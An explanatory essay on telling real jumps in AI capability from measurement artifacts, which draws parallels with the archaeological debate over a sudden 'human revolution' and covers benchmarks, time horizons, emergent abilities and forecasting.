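# Telling real jumps in AI capability from measurement artifacts, with lessons from the debate over behavioral modernity

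## The problem of inferring a sudden change from indirect evidence

Nobody can observe an ability directly. Archaeologists infer the mental abilities of early humans from beads, pigments and stone tools, and researchers infer the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems from test scores, task times and sales. When such evidence suddenly increases, the ability may have grown just as suddenly. It may also have grown at the same pace as before, or not at all, while the way it left evidence changed or people began collecting or measuring that evidence differently.

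Archaeologists have argued for decades over whether modern human behavior appeared suddenly. Ornaments, carvings and paintings become common in the archaeological record from about 50,000 years ago. Stibbard-Hawkes, in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, lists examples including paintings of wild pigs from Indonesia, about 45,500 years old, and carved ivory figures from Germany, up to about 35,000 years old. Many researchers took this change as the arrival of behavioral modernity, the supposed package of behaviors, such as symbolism and complex tools, that marks people as mentally like us. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, objected that much of the package appears tens of thousands of years earlier in the African Middle Stone Age (roughly 300,000 to 40,000 years ago), at sites far apart in space and time. They attributed the apparent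 suddenness to neglect of the African evidence and a bias toward Europe, whose Upper Paleolithic (the Eurasian period that began roughly 50,000 to 40,000 years ago) is rich in art.

In AI, the corresponding event is a bend in a graph. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score to date rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024, and by about 15.5 points a year from then to the end of 2025. The bend roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the models may really have started to improve faster. But the tests also changed over those years, which can make the same improvement look bigger.

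### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces scores on one of them, a broad knowledge test called MMLU. In 2020 the best model scored 43.9%, where random guessing would score 25%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much higher by answering correctly. A model could now be far better than its predecessor and still score about the same on MMLU.

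Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks to track progress over longer spans than any single test allows. The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date, so a frontier graph never falls and stays level until a model sets a new record.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. At that probability, a model with a three-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

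Archaeologists use "artifact" to mean an object that somebody made, while statisticians use it to mean a pattern that comes only from how something was measured or sampled. Below, archaeological objects are "finds", and the statistical kind is always a "measurement artifact".

### The chain from ability to trend

Several steps separate an ability from a line on a graph, and these steps are much the same for a population of early humans and a series of AI models.

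1. Capability is what a system or a population could do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it done. One word can cover several abilities here, and a leap in one of them can then pass for a leap in all.

2. Behavior is what people or models actually do in particular conditions. A band of foragers may have the minds for painting and no occasion to paint. For AI, much depends on elicitation: the prompts, tools, training and computing time that testers or developers use to get a model to show what it can do. Better conditions can bring out, all at once, an ability that was there before.

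3. Some behavior leaves traces and some does not. A story told at night leaves nothing, while a shell bead can last 100,000 years. A switch to a more durable material, or a company's decision to release a model it had kept private, can make an old ability look new.

4. Researchers recover only part of what remains. They dig in some regions and not in others, and they test the models they can get access to. A period that attracts more digging or more testing will seem richer than its neighbors.

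5. Someone then puts the traces on a scale, by counting the sites with ornaments, say, or the percentage of correct answers. The scale may stretch some differences and squeeze others, so that equal steps in ability become unequal steps in the score.

6. Finally, an analyst fits a trend, a line or curve through the points. The choice of curve can create a bend or smooth one away, especially when the points are few. The date at which a fitted trend changes its level or slope is a breakpoint.

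Shell beads, test scores and revenue are all proxies, which people observe and use as evidence of a capability. Living people provide the clearest example of how weak the connection between proxy and capability can be. Stibbard-Hawkes examined inventories of 256 objects from three African forager groups, the Hadza, the Mbuti and the G//ana. All three have complex languages, rituals and myths, and nobody doubts that their minds are modern. He concluded that these groups would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behavior. A future archaeologist who inferred their abilities directly from the surviving objects would seriously underestimate them.

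AI researchers have an easier time with some of these links because they can run the same model again with better tools or write a harder test, whereas archaeologists cannot retest a Middle Stone Age group. Test conditions still matter, though. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions, which might explain the missing speed-up. It also notes that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, which may be too short a period to reveal a change in the trend.

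The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Agreement among them is some reassurance, but less than agreement among three independent measures would be, because measures that share models and kinds of task can also share faults.

### Three shapes of change

"Sudden" can describe quite different histories. A jump is a one-off rise in level well above what the earlier trend predicted, with or without a later change in pace. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which appears on a graph as a steeper slope. There is also a history in which the ability rises steadily and only the score leaps, because the ability has passed some threshold that the test depends on. Invented numbers show the difference:

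| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability with a jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Ability with an acceleration | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 31 | 36 |
| Ability rising steadily | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Test score for the steady ability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the jump, ability rises by 2 units in every period except one, when it rises by 12. With the acceleration, the gain per period goes from 2 units to 5 and stays there. The last two rows describe a single case. Ability rises by 2 units every period, but every task on the test requires an ability of 17, so the score goes from zero to perfect between periods 4 and 5. A real test mixes easier and harder tasks, so its score would climb less abruptly, but still more abruptly than ability.

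The jump in the score can matter in practice, since someone who needs those tasks done has gained a great deal in period 5. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the underlying ability also jumped, or that it will now grow faster.

Something similar may have happened in prehistory, though the underlying change would have been in population rather than ability. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, argue that people in Middle Stone Age Africa had similar mental capacities throughout but expressed them unevenly. They also argue that connected populations took many millennia to reach the critical mass at which each generation reliably builds on the last. They reject a smooth climb as well, arguing that innovations came and went at different times in different regions, with long standstills between. If so, a single curve for the whole continent averages many separate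 histories and may match none of them.

A trend can also jump and accelerate together. In Epoch's April 2026 analysis, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the three accelerating measures best overall. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast.

### Why the same points fit several shapes

Suppose an observer has readings only for periods 2, 4, 6 and 8, and they are 12, 16, 28 and 35, each of which may be wrong by 3 units. The jump in the table passes within 2 units of all four readings, and so does the acceleration. Steady growth along a straight line can also stay within 3 units of every reading. For period 12, however, the jump projects an ability of 42, the straight line about 51 and the acceleration 56. The observer cannot tell from the readings which is right, so the forecast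 depends mostly on which shape they choose.

Real AI data are better than this, though not by as much as the number of models would suggest. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 bend began with 149 models, but only the 17 that set records counted toward the frontier. From those, Epoch estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, with the breakpoint between March 2023 and August 2024 (both 90% intervals). It compared the bent line only with a straight one and left a smoothly steepening curve for later. When it tried eight different shapes in April 2026, several curves that steepen over time predicted the data about as well as the best one on any single measure, and Epoch concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. These results are fairly good evidence that measured progress sped up, but poor evidence about whether the pace stepped up once or is still rising.

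The newest data points, which forecasters care about most, tend to be the worst measured. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left few tasks that could set an upper limit, and Lee judged that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

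### What hangs on it for forecasters

Each shape leads to a different forecast. On the steady trend in the table, ability reaches 100 in period 46. With the jump, it reaches 100 in period 41, and every other later milestone also comes five periods early. With the acceleration, it reaches 100 in period 21, and more distant milestones move forward by even more. The threshold doesn't change when ability reaches any milestone.

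The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes a little under four doublings. That is about 26 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 15 if it doubles every four. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives a faster assumed doubling time as one reason for moving a forecast earlier. Kokotajlo had cut his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his middle estimate for the arrival of AI that a company would value above its entire staff of human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

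Good forecasters distinguish faster progress from a sudden jump. In August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with a historical figure closer to 210. He thought progress was somewhat faster, maybe by half, but noted that there had been no very large jump, even though several developers had by then trained much bigger models.

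By November 2026 the stakes were higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data, and its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment was the biggest single reason they had drastically changed their forecasts. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

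All of that depends on an uncertain slope. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot redo the work. If the true figure is near 1.1, little has changed, and the people who raised the alarm will lose credibility that they may need for a later, better-founded warning. But if it is near 3, waiting for cleaner data would mean losing months of preparation out of the year or so that the forecasts allow.

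## The case for and against a sudden human revolution

The idea of a human revolution grew out of a large, well-documented change in Europe. In *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, Mellars (2002) counted at least a dozen shifts in the archaeological record there between about 43,000 and 35,000 radiocarbon years ago (calendar ages run a few thousand years older). Toolmakers switched from broad flakes to long, regular blades and began shaping bone, antler and ivory into complex tools. Beads and pendants became more common, some made of shells from several hundred kilometers away. People carved figures of animals and humans, drew animals on the walls of the Chauvet cave in France and played flutes made from bird bones. The number of occupied sites also rose sharply in the best-studied areas. Mellars compared the transformation to the later invention of farming.

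Prehistorians had been calling this the Upper Paleolithic revolution since the 1970s. The archaeologist John Shea recounts in *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011) that they began to treat it as a worldwide event in the late 1980s, after a Cambridge conference titled "The Human Revolution". Mellars and Chris Stringer edited the 1989 volume of the same name. From then on, prehistorians used the revolution to divide people like us from everyone earlier, wherever they had lived.

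But the European change coincided closely with the arrival of a new population. Neanderthals had been developing in Europe for some 250,000 years, and the ornaments, figurines and flutes turn up at about the time *Homo sapiens* spread across the continent. Archaeologists dispute whether the last Neanderthals had already invented some of the blades and bone tools on their own. Either way, the European record can contain a real jump even if no single population suddenly changed, because the newcomers could have developed their habits elsewhere over any length of time. To find out how fast those habits developed, archaeologists have to look at where the newcomers came from.

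### Modern skeletons without modern behavior

That place was Africa, where the evidence posed a puzzle. Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, put the evolution of the modern skeleton in Africa between 150,000 and 50,000 years ago. Yet the earliest Africans with modern or nearly modern skeletons left much the same kinds of remains as the Neanderthals. Their tools and campsites suggested that people had bodies like ours for tens of thousands of years before they behaved like us. The gap has grown since then because older fossils have been found. Shea gives ages of up to 195,000 years for *Homo sapiens* in Ethiopia, nearly 150,000 years before the supposed revolution.

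Klein explained the gap by a change in the brain. He listed ten traits that archaeologists can detect from 50,000 to 40,000 years ago onward, including indisputable art, standardized bone tools, elaborate graves, fishing, and stone tools that varied much more across places and periods. He thought the traits belonged together and had appeared abruptly. Earlier advances in behavior had broadly coincided with brain growth. For instance, the oldest stone tools known in 1995 dated from about 2.4 million years ago, around the time that brains in our lineage began to expand. (Archaeologists have since found older tools.) Klein therefore argued that the simplest explanation for another abrupt advance was another change in the brain, which gave people the full modern capacity for culture. This change would also explain why *Homo sapiens* could then leave Africa and replace the Neanderthals. By 2000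 he was proposing a "selectively advantageous genetic mutation", in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) reprints.

One cause would account for the new behavior, the long delay and the spread out of Africa, but this explanation is hard to test. Klein acknowledged that the brain had reached roughly its present size more than 150,000 years ago, so any later change must have been in its internal organization, which leaves almost no trace on skulls. Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* (2002) reported research in Germany on a gene related to language as new support for his theory. But geneticists later found the same variant of the gene, FOXP2, in Neanderthal DNA, so that variant cannot be what set later *Homo sapiens* apart from Neanderthals.

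### The African dates

McBrearty and Brooks disputed that the change was abrupt. If there had been a revolution, its components should appear late and together. They looked for eight of them in the African Middle Stone Age: blades and microliths (very small stone tools), bone tools, a wider geographic range, specialized hunting, food from water, long-distance trade, the systematic use of pigment, and art and decoration. They found that the components appeared early and separately.

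The table gives early examples for six of the eight. The dates come from Mellars, from McBrearty and Tryon (2006), from *Earliest Known Use of Marine Resources by Neanderthals* and from *Climate Change, Genetics or Human Choice*. So some of this evidence is newer than the argument it supports.

| Component | Early African example | Age in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blades, pigment | Kapthurin Formation, Kenya | over 285,000 | McBrearty and Tryon |
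| Shellfish as food | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | 164,000 | *Earliest Known Use of Marine Resources by Neanderthals* |
| Barbed bone points | Katanda, Democratic Republic of the Congo | about 90,000 (disputed) | Mellars |
| Engraved pigment | Blombos Cave, South Africa | 75,000–80,000 | Mellars |
| Shell beads | Blombos Cave, South Africa | about 75,000 | *Climate Change, Genetics or Human Choice* |
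| Microliths, stone from elsewhere | Klasies River Mouth, South Africa | about 70,000 | Mellars |

The strongest evidence against a late start comes from Blombos Cave. Excavators there found two pieces of ochre, a red mineral pigment, with criss-cross patterns cut along their edges. Mellars called them the earliest unambiguous examples of intentional design recorded anywhere. Excavators also found beads made from the shells of a small estuary snail, which people apparently wore as a necklace. At Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel, just outside Africa, people buried their dead with a deer antler and a boar's jaw 90,000 to 110,000 years ago. Perforated seashells from Qafzeh are at least 50,000 years older than the similar ornaments that became widespread in Europe.

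This evidence shifted the view of even Mellars, who had co-edited the founding volume on the human revolution. By 2002 he accepted that many, if not most, of the distinctive Upper Paleolithic technologies existed in Africa at least 20,000 to 30,000 years before they reached Europe.

McBrearty and Brooks were right about European bias to the extent that archaeologists had treated the European sequence, in which one population replaced another, as the timetable for the whole species. This criticism applies less to Klein, who argued that the change happened first in Africa and reached western Europe last, so the case against him has to rest on the early dates.

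They proposed instead that the package was assembled gradually in Africa and then exported to the rest of the world. They also proposed counting some older African fossils as *Homo sapiens*, which would place the origin of the species 250,000 to 300,000 years ago, around when the first Middle Stone Age tools appeared. Body and behavior would then have started to change together, with no gap between them to explain.

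### The trait list as a measuring instrument

Both sides used a trait list much as AI researchers use a benchmark. The list has a fixed set of items, and a population passes an item when somebody finds evidence of it. But nobody had agreed on a pass mark, so researchers looking at the same finds could arrive at different dates. Based on the table above, a researcher who accepts any single component would date modern behavior to more than 285,000 years ago. One who requires all of them would date it to about 70,000 years ago. One who also requires pictures of animals would date it to roughly 50,000 to 45,000 years ago, the age of the oldest known animal paintings, in Indonesia.

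The choice of traits is also a problem. Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean, two archaeologists who have excavated on the South African coast, criticized the list in *The Origin of Modern Human Behavior* (2003). They objected that many of the traits came from the rich European record and suited European conditions, which made them a poor test for Africa, a mostly tropical and subtropical continent. For example, one of Klein's ten traits is the ability to live in the coldest parts of Eurasia, which people living in Kenya could not have demonstrated even if their minds were fully modern.

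They also objected that many traits have other, often simpler explanations. People may start eating shellfish and small game because their numbers have grown and large animals have become scarce, and they can only eat shellfish if they live near water. Neanderthals at Bajondillo Cave in southern Spain were gathering shellfish about 150,000 years ago, nearly as early as the people at Pinnacle Point, so this trait doesn't distinguish the two populations as it was supposed to. Finally, Henshilwood and Marean objected that no theory explained why many of the traits should require a modern mind.

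Researchers disagree even about the beads. The Middle Stone Age shells from Blombos are significantly larger than the ones people wore there in the Later Stone Age, the African period that followed. One team inferred that the earlier wearers chose exceptionally large shells. *Climate Change, Genetics or Human Choice* disputes this and considers whether the snails themselves used to be bigger.

One response to a bad list is to keep only the item that seems most closely tied to the mind, which for many researchers is the use of symbols. Shea reports that Henshilwood, Marean and Mellars all continued to treat it as a crucial part of modern behavior. That criterion is now in doubt too. Archaeologists commonly infer symbol use from objects that appear to have no practical use, but a bead can please its wearer without standing for anything. Kuipers, Soressi and Zwart (2026) argue in *Symbolism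 Without Symbols* that the inference is unsound.

### Variation instead of progress

Shea proposed giving up the search for modernity and measuring how varied people's behavior was. He used stone tools because they are nearly indestructible and turn up everywhere early humans lived. He kept to eastern Africa, which has the longest continuous record of our species, to avoid confusing the comparison with regional differences. His scale was a set of five basic ways of working stone that the British archaeologist Grahame Clark had defined in 1969. They range from the simplest, knocking flakes off a river pebble, to making small geometric pieces that fit into handles.

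Shea then noted which of the five were present at sites between 284,000 and 6,000 years old. A revolution should appear as a burst of new methods, and steady progress as a gradual increase in their number. He found neither pattern, since the variety was wide from the beginning and the small geometric pieces occur in both the oldest and the youngest collections.

He had another reason to doubt that simple tools are evidence of simple minds. People today sometimes make tools by hurriedly striking pebbles, and the results are indistinguishable from those of *Homo habilis*, which lived about two million years ago. People in Australia were grinding the edges of their stone tools more than 30,000 years ago. That method is missing from his East African sample, but no anthropologist would attribute that difference to brains.

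Clark's scheme is, as Shea called it, a "crude instrument". It records only whether a method is present, so it can't distinguish something people did once from something they did every day. It also leaves out ornaments, art and graves, on which Klein had relied heavily. Shea's result is strong evidence against a revolution in East African stone-working, but a change in symbolic life could have happened without appearing on his chart.

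### Regional histories that do not line up

Scerri and Will covered more kinds of evidence and examined Africa region by region. They concluded that recent finds don't support a modern package, a gradual emergence across the continent, or a direct link to changes in the brain. Decades of research had found no threshold at which the complete package appears, only innovations that came and went in individual regions.

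*78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* reports no radical change between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago at Panga ya Saidi, a cave on the Kenyan coast. New traits came together slowly and were present only some of the time, while older ways of working stone continued beside newer ones. But stone tools there did change abruptly about 68,000 years ago, according to *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026), when toolmakers switched from medium-sized pieces, mostly limestone, to small pieces of quartz and chert. Tools stayed small through all 15 later layers of occupation, whichever technique people used to make them. This lasting jump came well before the supposed revolution and occurred in one trait, without the rest of the package.

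The order of events was different again at Kisese II, a rock shelter in Tanzania. Using 29 radiocarbon dates, *Middle and Later Stone Age chronology of Kisese II rockshelter* reports that ostrich eggshell beads and small blunted blades appeared by 46,000 to 42,000 years ago, before the wider shift in stone-working began 39,000 to 34,000 years ago. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *No sudden upheaval* describes toolmakers in southern Africa who recombined techniques they already had, at different times in different places.

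All this counts against a smooth accumulation as well as against a revolution. The gradual picture owes something to the habit of listing the earliest example of each trait, as the table of African dates does. Suppose there are two regions and four traits, A to D:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use in the east | A | A, B | none | none | C | A |
| In use in the south | none | none | C | C, D | none | D |
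| Number in use anywhere | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Number seen so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom row rises steadily to four, but neither region ever has more than two traits at once, and the number in use goes up and down. A count of first appearances cannot fall, for the same reason that a graph of the AI frontier cannot. McBrearty and Brooks needed only a few secure early finds to refute the claim that the traits arrived as a package, everywhere at once, 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. To show a gradual build-up, they would have needed evidence that traits stayed in use after they appeared, and in many regions the traits did not.

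### Rare before, routine after

Defenders of a late change can accept nearly all of these early finds. Klein wrote in 2000 that people before 50,000 years ago "progressively anticipated living people in their behavior", but he claimed that only remains from after about 40,000 years ago *routinely* imply the ingenuity and social complexity of recent hunter-gatherers. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he also held that claims for an earlier change would have to rest on relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers.

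By that standard, the two engraved pieces from Blombos were weak evidence when their discoverers published them in 2002, though archaeologists have described more since. Kisese II has yielded over 5,000 beads and bead fragments, and once beads appear there, they continue into the later layers. At Border Cave in South Africa, Villa et al. (2012) found a cluster of traits from 44,000 to 42,000 years ago: eggshell beads, engraved bones, bone arrowheads, and small stone pieces fixed in place with pitch. They denied that this was a revolution, partly because people had known some of the techniques and materials earlier but scarcely used them. But Klein had long described a pattern close to this one.

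Another defense is to reject most of the early evidence as irrelevant. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* argues for a "qualitative leap" to symbolic thought and treats early blades, pigment grinding, long-distance exchange and shellfishing as economic activities that a clever but non-symbolic mind could manage. This accounts for the oldest rows in the table of African dates, but not for the engravings and beads from Blombos, which are far too old for a change 50,000 years ago.

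The revolution may therefore have to be dated earlier than 50,000 years ago. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes very long periods of little change that ended around 100,000 years ago, when innovations began to accumulate. *Homo sapiens* then expanded beyond Africa about 70,000 years ago and had driven every other kind of human to extinction by about 40,000 years ago. *Lithic technological responses to Late Pleistocene glacial cycling at Pinnacle Point* gives a similar chronology for South Africa, with the first signs of modern behavior around 160,000 years ago and more common, widespread evidence from about 100,000 years ago. This would still be a substantial change of pace, but it would be spread over tens of thousands of years, which is hard to reconcile with a single mutation 50,000 years ago.

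Shea points out that signs of modern behavior often appear at a few sites, or for a few thousand years, and then vanish. He argues that a landmark in human evolution would hardly come and go like that. A defender of the late change can reply that the early traditions died out because people still lacked something that later allowed traditions to last. Klein would say the missing thing was in the brain, while Scerri and Will point mainly to the size of populations and the contact between them. Counting beads cannot settle which of these two explanations is right, because both predict that beads would be rare at first and common later.

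Klein's standard of proof also biases the result. Requiring large numbers of objects favors the period with the most people, the best preservation and the most excavation, and the later period probably has the advantage in all three. He had good reason to be wary of a few odd scratches, but with a strict enough standard, the record would appear to show a late revolution even if people's abilities had not changed.

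### Current views

Recent work has mostly moved away from both original positions. Dehqani and Hashemi (2025) reviewed early symbolic behavior and found that neither a rapid revolution nor a gradual accumulation describes it adequately. They preferred a "sawtooth" pattern, credited to Scerri and Will, in which traits appear, disappear and return at different times and places. Gradual change still has support over much longer spans. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) covers 3.3 million years and finds that cultural traits and the ways people passed them on became more complex together. The two results are compatible, since a slow rise over millions of years can contain many local reversals.

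The philosophers Meneganzin and Currie (2022) use the term "Rubicon expectation" for the assumption that there must have been a single line to cross. Scerri and Will call the modernity package "theoretically obsolete", and Shea thinks the argument over it has wasted time and research money.

A late change in the brain remains possible. Mellars wrote in 2002 that nobody could rule out a fairly sudden development in human mentality, whether from a mutation or from a population crash, and nothing found in Africa since then has ruled it out. But Klein proposed the mutation to explain why a set of traits appeared abruptly 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. Archaeologists now have good evidence that several of those traits are much older and that the traits never appeared all together. They still need to explain why traditions that had often died out began to last, and why *Homo sapiens* then replaced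 every other kind of human.

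## Scoring rules that make gradual progress look sudden

Many benchmarks give full marks for a correct answer and nothing for a nearly correct one, much as the archaeologists' trait list recorded each trait only as present or absent. Steady improvement can then produce a jump in the score.

Suppose an answer takes ten steps and a single mistake makes it wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p to the tenth power.

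| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Improving from 50% to 80% per step adds only about 11 points to the score. Improving from 80% to 95% is half as large a gain but adds 49 points. Near the top, the score again understates progress. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its score rises only from 90% to 99%. The climb is steeper for tasks with more steps, which matters for tasks that take people hours.

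Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too. A model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and that probability can rise gradually for a long time before it overtakes that of the most probable wrong answer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle, whose chance of clearing it rises sharply even though the height of their jump grows steadily.

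### Abilities that seemed to appear with size

Researchers first argued about this when comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. GPT-3, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

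The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context when shown one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. But PaLM, a later model without the redesign they proposed, beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Forecasters could not have predicted this by extending the flat line from smaller models, and they worried that a dangerous ability might arrive with as little warning.

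Wei and colleagues warned that giving credit only for exact answers might make many small improvements look like one large one. On six of the tasks where scores rose abruptly, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the correct text. Loss was already improving among small models whose scores were close to random. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the abrupt gains, partly because such gains also occurred on classification tasks, which have no steps that could earn partial credit.

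The dispute was about model size rather than dates. But developers were training larger models over time, so an ability that appeared suddenly as size increased could also appear suddenly when plotted by date.

### Jumps made by the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical model. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

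loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

The model then gets one token right with probability exp(−loss), and all L tokens of an answer right with probability exp(−L × loss). Both formulas are smooth, but for long answers, a graph of the second probability against model size stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, roughly L × (1 − exp(−loss)), falls much more evenly. The second formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this is false but found that the formula matched the published curves well.

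They then tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model sizes. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer), the models improved smoothly with size.

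They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic got answers right more often than chance. The ten-step example shows why the number of questions matters. A model that gets each step right half the time answers about one question in 1,024 correctly, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions but get about ten right on a test of 10,000.

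For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Claimed emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of its 39 preferred scoring rules, and more than 92% of them came from two, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage depends partly on how many tasks used those two rules, so a better test is to hold the tasks fixed and change the rule. The researchers did this for LaMDA, a Google model, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

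Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

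These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, and they give strong evidence that one did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that they had not shown that every reported jump arose this way, or that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### When only a complete answer is useful

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often want an exact answer. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is not much use even though it is close. The Windows on Theory essay extends the point to reasoning, where one wrong step can make the later steps wrong too. It adds that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. In such cases, a model's usefulness really can jump while its underlying skills improve smoothly.

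Current tests of office work show how far apart the two kinds of score can be. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of individual criteria on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 long projects, but met all the criteria on just 3% of the projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and the leading models averaged 65%. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer releases from the same two developers, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

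If models keep improving at a constant pace, the share of projects they complete will probably stay low for a while and then climb quickly. This assumes that their failures are scattered across different requirements. A model that always fails the same requirement will complete no projects until it learns to meet it, however much it improves elsewhere.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

Wei also replied that some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. On a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even cross-entropy loss had a large kink. On another task, several measures that gave partial credit rose sharply at the same model size.

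*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found more such cases by plotting test scores against loss instead of size. The researchers trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of math word problems called GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2. For MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice, which has no threshold. Scores climbed gradually after that point rather than jumping, but a forecaster with data only from the flat stretch would have missed the coming improvement.

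MMLU may have a turning point because it tests two abilities at once. A model needs to know the answer and to understand that it should pick one of four lettered options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, separated the two. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of a test's form while building a model, for example by including practice questions in the same format. This differs from cheating with the actual test questions, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

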